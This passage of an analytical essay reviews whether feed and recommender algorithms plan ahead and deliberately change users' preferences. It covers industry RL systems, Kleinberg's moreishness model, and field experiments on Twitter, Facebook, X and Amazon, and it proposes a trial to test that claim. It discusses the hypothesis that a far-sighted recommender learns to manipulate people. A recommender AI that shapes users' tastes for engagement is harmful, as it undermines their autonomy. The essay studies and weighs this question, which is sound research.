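Some of the newest feeds are "generative". They represent each post by a short code and produce codes one after another, much as a language model produces words, but most still choose among existing posts. They don't necessarily look further ahead than other feeds. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the RL in two such systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, trains the model to agree with an existing ranker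 and doesn't optimize long-term reward. OneRec-Think, a version with language-model reasoning, mostly learns to predict the user's next interaction. X's published formula looks a similarly short way ahead, because it weights only immediate responses.

Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian company VK, built a music recommender that plans much more explicitly. Before it picks a track, it samples several possible sequences of eight tracks. A model of the listener predicts whether they would like each track and how much of it they would play. The recommender then picks the first track of the sequence with the highest predicted total. The listener model takes earlier tracks into account, so a plan can include a song because it makes the listener more likely to enjoy the next one.

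This kind of search can also make a myopic recommender look further ahead. When the researchers added it to a model trained only to predict which tracks people would respond well to, that model scored slightly higher than the one trained by RL. But the same listener model was used both to select the sequences and to grade them, so some of the improvement may come from that listener model's errors. The researchers used only recorded data and name live testing as a next step.

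The growing number of options a feed can choose from matters here as much as how far ahead it looks. A ranker that scores posts separately has as many options as there are posts, while a system that scores whole lists has billions. A feed that also generated its own videos would not be limited to what people had uploaded, so a system that learned to plan far ahead would have many more ways to change its users.

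| System | Method | How far ahead the training signal reaches | Compares sequences before showing anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's REINFORCE recommender | Learned long-run value | 4–10 hours | No |
| SlateQ | Learned long-run value | An unspecified number of days | No |
| RecoMind | Learned long-run value | The rest of the session | No, only simulates in training |
| Kuaishou's viewer–author model | Learned long-run value | Later encounters with the same author | No |
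| Pinterest's revisit label | Prediction of one event | Up to 6 days | No |
| Pinterest's downstream rewards | Prediction of later actions | Mostly the rest of the session | No |
| SWIM | Comparison of lists | The session in training, one list when choosing | Yes |
| VK's music recommender (offline only) | Learned value plus simulation | The session in training, eight tracks when choosing | Yes |

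All of these systems train on something that happens after the immediate response, so long-horizon optimization is well established in the industry, but planning is much rarer. The live results are all changes in behavior on the app, and none distinguishes a change in what users want from a change in what the feed offers.

### What a small gain in retention means

Even a 0.048 percent increase in daily users matters to Kuaishou, which has more than 400 million of them. If the gains from the test held for everyone, Kuaishou would gain about 190,000 daily users. Average time spent, already over two hours a day, would rise by about 25 seconds per person, or 2.8 million hours a day in total. Advertising revenue depends on both the number of users and the time they spend, and the gains can add up for a company that finds several such improvements a year.

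The effect on the typical user would be tiny. Someone who opens the app six days a week would open it on one additional day in nearly seven years. That could happen without any change in people's tastes, for example if the feed repeated itself less often or placed a dull video later in the list. An A/B test measures only the combined effect, so the small total doesn't show how much, if any, came from changing people's tastes.

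A small average gain also doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people. If one user in a thousand went from three days a week to six and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by about 0.05 percent, which is roughly what Kuaishou measured. The company could check how the gain was distributed among users.

Published papers may not be typical of the industry, because companies have little reason to describe failed experiments or their most valuable methods. A successful test doesn't prove that the company launched the system. YouTube's papers are more than seven years old. Its ranker may now look much further ahead than it did in 2019, or the company may have replaced RL with labels like Pinterest's.

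## What field studies show about feeds changing people, and whether planning explains it

The live tests at YouTube, Pinterest and Kuaishou recorded what people did in the app, but to learn whether a feed changes what people think or want, researchers have to ask them. Several groups have now done so with thousands of users at a time. A feed can change what people see without changing what they think or want, though. Even if a feed does change people, that supports Russell's argument only if training favored certain posts because they had that effect.

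### Longer sessions that leave people worse off

Some of the harm people attribute to feeds can occur even if the algorithm neither changes users nor plans ahead. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed's user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

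In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness, and the user then continues automatically. Otherwise the deliberate side decides. It gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until the impulsive side lets go. This gives:

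expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants and the second covers the overrun. When deciding deliberately whether to open the app, the user anticipates the overrun and doesn't open it if the net value is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
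|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop watching | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that measured only session length couldn't tell whether longer sessions came from more interesting videos or from videos that were harder to stop watching. If it kept raising p, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, at which point the user would get nothing out of a visit, and then abruptly quit.

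In this model, what the user wants never changes. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption alters what a person gets from future consumption. They also assume that the company is trying to make its users happy but misreads their behavior. A ranker that predicts only whether the user will go on to the next video would favor moreish videos even with a discount factor of zero. Foresight would help the user very little, because a learner rewarded for total viewing over many visits would have a reason to stop only just before the user quits, when the visit is worth almost nothing to the user.

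Moreish content isn't always bad in the model. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also more worthwhile, engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. The company can't identify the point where they diverge from session lengths alone.

### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured a similar gap on Twitter between what the feed promoted and what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed each user's two sets together and asked the user about every tweet.

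The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers were spread). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility toward the user's political opponents, by 0.24, and users felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the service longer. That is what one would expect if people found political tweets hard to stop reading, although the survey can't show that this was the reason.

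Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies use A/B tests to select ranking algorithms for retention, and people return to things they enjoy. But readers reported more of all four emotions. If those tests did select for a mood, it wasn't simply a pleasant one.

The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A feed that follows people's considered wishes could therefore still leave them hearing mainly from people who agree with them.

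This is good evidence about what Twitter's ranking selected, but much weaker evidence that the ranking changed anyone. Users reported how they felt just after reading a tweet, and brief irritation may fade within hours.

### Switching the ranking off

The largest test of whether ranking changes attitudes ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the lead author's university. Meta researchers worked on the project, but the company couldn't censor the findings, and the academics had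 the final say over the text.

People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both services. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in their political knowledge or in polarization, whether measured by positions on issues or by feelings about the other party.

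A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The reduction had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. In a third experiment, Guess and others removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Opinions again did not change, but these users knew less about the news, because much of what people reshare comes from reliable outlets. The feed affected what people knew within a few months, but that was apparently too short a time for it to affect their politics. This fits Freitas-Groff's distinction between telling people something new and changing what they want.

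These results are strong evidence against one version of the worry, that Facebook's ranking was quickly making American adults more partisan in late 2020. They are much less informative about what the ranking had already done to long-time users.

### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether switching a ranked feed off undoes the effects of switching it on. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the ranking on for some people and off for others.

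These are the results in percent, by the feed people started with and the one they were assigned:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
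| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on all three political questions and ended up close to those who had been using it all along. People who switched away from it stayed where they were. The second comparison had about three times as many participants, so a lack of participants doesn't explain its null result. As in the Meta experiments, neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

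Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies partly in whom people follow. X's ranking showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organizations. Users who switched to the ranking began to follow more conservative activists. They would have kept following those accounts after switching back, so about 60 percent more of the posts in their chronological feeds would have come from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

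The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people had chosen their original feed. Those who had opted for the chronological one were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they liked being in control. The random assignment still makes it fairly clear that switching on the ranked feed shifted the opinions of people who started without it.

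It is much less clear that X's software shifted people's politics because doing so raised engagement. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among the people who switched the ranking on, but the ranked feed also contained a fifth more posts from entertainment accounts, which could explain the increase even if nobody's politics had changed. The rightward tilt also has several possible causes. Conservative activists may have been better at writing posts that draw replies, or Elon Musk, the company's owner, may have wanted the tilt. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his wishes alone are a less convincing explanation.

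Even the lasting part of the effect doesn't require foresight. X's 2026 formula rewards a predicted follow immediately, although the follow keeps shaping what the user sees for years. The 2023 formula may have been different, but on any service that rewards follows or subscriptions, a myopic learner can make lasting changes to what a person sees, because the first step counts as an immediate response.

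### YouTube's pull and its users' choices

Researchers have used two main methods to study rabbit holes on YouTube. Some create fake profiles, known as sock puppets, have them watch videos and record what YouTube suggests next. Others track what real people watch and how they got there. According to Milli and colleagues, studies that followed the early warnings about rabbit holes found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and through links on other sites. Gauthier and colleagues describe the audits of YouTube as finding little evidence of filter bubbles.

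A sock puppet can show which way the recommendations pull, but not whether they change anybody, because it has no tastes to change. Data on real viewers are better for this, and the importance of outside links is decent evidence that many people went looking for extreme videos. Subscriptions are harder to interpret. If somebody subscribed to a channel last year because YouTube recommended it, an auditor who looks at this week's viewing will count each visit as the viewer's own choice. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their chronological baseline, since Twitter's ranking had probably influenced whom their participants followed.

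### Changing what the ranking favors

Researchers can change which posts a feed favors instead of switching it on or off, even without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and reordered them within about three seconds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostility or antidemocratic sentiment, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those that showed at least four.

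The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. They all saw their normal feed for the first three days. The extension then pushed the flagged posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut exposure by about 91 percent, and added flagged posts for others. Participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but that effect was gone by the final survey.

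The warmth results show that the choice of posts can change how people feel about each other within a week. They don't show that X's own ranking was doing this, since the researchers decided which posts to move. The evidence on whether such changes increase engagement weighs mildly against Russell's argument. Neither treatment significantly affected how long people used X or how often they liked or reposted things, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. But a sample of this size could easily miss gains as small as the ones that matter to Kuaishou.

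*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique in a much larger experiment, altering the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. It assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another inserted news from 95 credible outlets.

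On average, the five new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the change undid about two and a half years of growth. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

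With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If hostility reliably kept people scrolling, reducing it should have reduced the time spent on all three services. The increase on X suggests that making people more hostile would not necessarily have helped a far-sighted learner there increase engagement. This evidence is weak because the alternatives also changed the feeds in other ways, and a pooled average could hide a ranking that reduced both hostility and time spent.

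### Whether Amazon made it harder to change one's mind

The experiments mostly measured political attitudes, which are a small part of what people want. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looked for a broader kind of preference shift in 20 years of Amazon book ratings. The idea was that if a company profits from predictable customers, its recommendations might make it harder for people to move on from a genre they used to like.

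Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had introduced in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) and tested on film ratings. It is meant to measure how much effort people must make before a recommender registers that their tastes have changed. For each genre, the method adds up a reader's ratings in a period, giving more weight to books that fit the genre well. A score more than two standard deviations above the reader's recent average counts as unusually high interest, and one more than two below it counts as unusually low. When a reader's interest falls from unusually high to unusually low, the barrier is the sum of the scores in the periods between. If a thriller fan has two intermediate periods, with scores of 4 and 3, the barrier is 7. If the same decline takes four intermediate periods, with scores of 4, 4, 3 and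 3, the barrier is 14.

Among just over 50,000 readers, the barrier grew by about 1.8 percent a year from 1998 to 2018, or about 43 percent in total, after adjusting for how many books each person had rated. The trend is far too consistent to be chance, but it is weak evidence about Amazon's recommendations.

One reason is that the data contain no recommendations, only ratings, which people mostly give to books they have already bought. If publishers had started releasing longer thriller series, readers might have taken longer to leave the genre whatever Amazon suggested, and the barrier would have risen in the same way. The study also had no comparison group of readers without recommendations.

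The sample is also a problem. The dataset covers about 15 million people, but the analysis could use only about 1 in 300 of them, because the barrier is defined only for people who rated many books and whose interest in a genre went from high to low. This is especially awkward for the theory, because a reader whom the recommendations successfully kept on thrillers would be left out of the analysis. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun".

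The result was different in an older study of the film site MovieLens, which Rystrøm also describes. The range of films that users encountered narrowed slightly over time, but it narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations than for people who ignored them. MovieLens is a university project with no advertising to sell, so its recommender may have narrowed users' choices less than a commercial one would. Still, the comparison shows why we can't attribute a trend among users to the recommender without knowing what happened to similar people who didn't use it.

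### What a few months can rule out

All of these experiments could have missed slow effects. Suppose ranked feeds caused all of the growth in the gap between the parties, which was 0.6 degrees a year, and switching to a chronological feed stopped that growth immediately. After three months, the two groups would differ by 0.15 degrees. With 23,000 people divided evenly, researchers could reliably detect that difference only if answers varied from person to person by about 4 degrees or less, and on a 100-degree scale they vary much more. So the Meta experiments would probably have missed the effect even if ranking had been the main cause of polarization for years.

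Experiments that switch people to a chronological feed can also miss an effect for other reasons. As the X experiment suggests, people may keep the opinions and follow lists that the ranked feed gave them. Their friends still use the ranked feed and may pass on its influence in conversation. Politicians and publishers also keep writing posts to suit the algorithm, and the chronological feed still contains those posts, a point Milli and colleagues stress. An experiment that changes one person's feed can't measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

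Slow effects, though, would not support the claim that feeds change people on purpose, because the slower a change is, the more likely it is to be a side effect. If an opinion takes five years to shift, the posts that shifted it would get no credit for that from a reward that covers a few hours, or from an A/B test that ends within months.

The positive results establish that what a feed shows people can change their opinions, and that X's ranking did, but none of these researchers varied what a company trained its system to maximize. A ranker that optimized only for the next click could have produced the pattern Gauthier and colleagues found, and so could one that was deliberately shifting people's politics.

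### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate these explanations, a company would have to randomly assign users to feeds that differ only in how they were trained. YouTube's SlateQ test did part of this, but the engineers didn't report asking users what they wanted before and after.

Adding a survey would help but wouldn't be enough. A far-sighted feed might show people better documentaries because these make for longer sessions, and the documentaries might change their interests as a side effect. The experiment therefore needs a third feed, trained to look just as far ahead but on the assumption that nothing it shows will change anyone's tastes. This applies the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering to real people. The company could train both far-sighted feeds in a simulator built from its logs, as Carroll and colleagues did, and hold the simulated users'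 tastes fixed for one of them.

| Which feeds change people's preferences most | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three about equally | The changes are side effects of ranking, and looking ahead adds little |
| Both far-sighted feeds, about equally | Looking ahead alters what the feed shows, but not because of how people will change |
| Only the far-sighted feed trained on changeable users | Training favored some posts because they change people |
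| None of them | The effects are too small or too slow, or the feeds don't look far enough ahead |

During the trial, the company would have to stop choosing among versions by their retention figures, because such selection would give even the myopic feed some of the benefits of foresight. It should also look separately at new users, whom the feed hasn't yet changed, and report the distribution of effects as well as the average.

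Researchers should measure changes in people away from the feed. They could ask participants about their interests and opinions at the start and every few months, and let them choose articles on a separate website. At the end, all three groups would spend several weeks on an identical feed, as Freitas-Groff proposed, to see whether the differences last. This feed would need to show everyone posts from the same fixed set of accounts, because in an ordinary chronological feed each person's follow list would carry over the influence of the earlier feed. The researchers could then test Russell's prediction directly by checking whether people from the far-sighted group had become easier to predict.

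To detect a difference as small as the 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found, the trial would need about 21,500 people in each group to complete the final survey. In their experiment, the last survey drew fewer than a quarter as many responses as the first. At that rate, three groups would require nearly 300,000 volunteers. Most universities could not recruit that many, but Pinterest tested RecoMind on 40 million people. Consent may be the harder requirement, since the company would have to tell participants that one of the feeds might learn to manipulate them.

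Outsiders could attempt a smaller version with a browser extension. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million responses such as likes and shares, which might be enough to train one simple reranker with a discount factor of zero and another with a factor close to 1. Each could only rearrange the 30 to 50 posts the platform had already picked, and only on desktop computers. If people's opinions ended up the same under both rerankers, that would be weak evidence about X's or YouTube's own systems, which choose from far more posts and learn from far more data.
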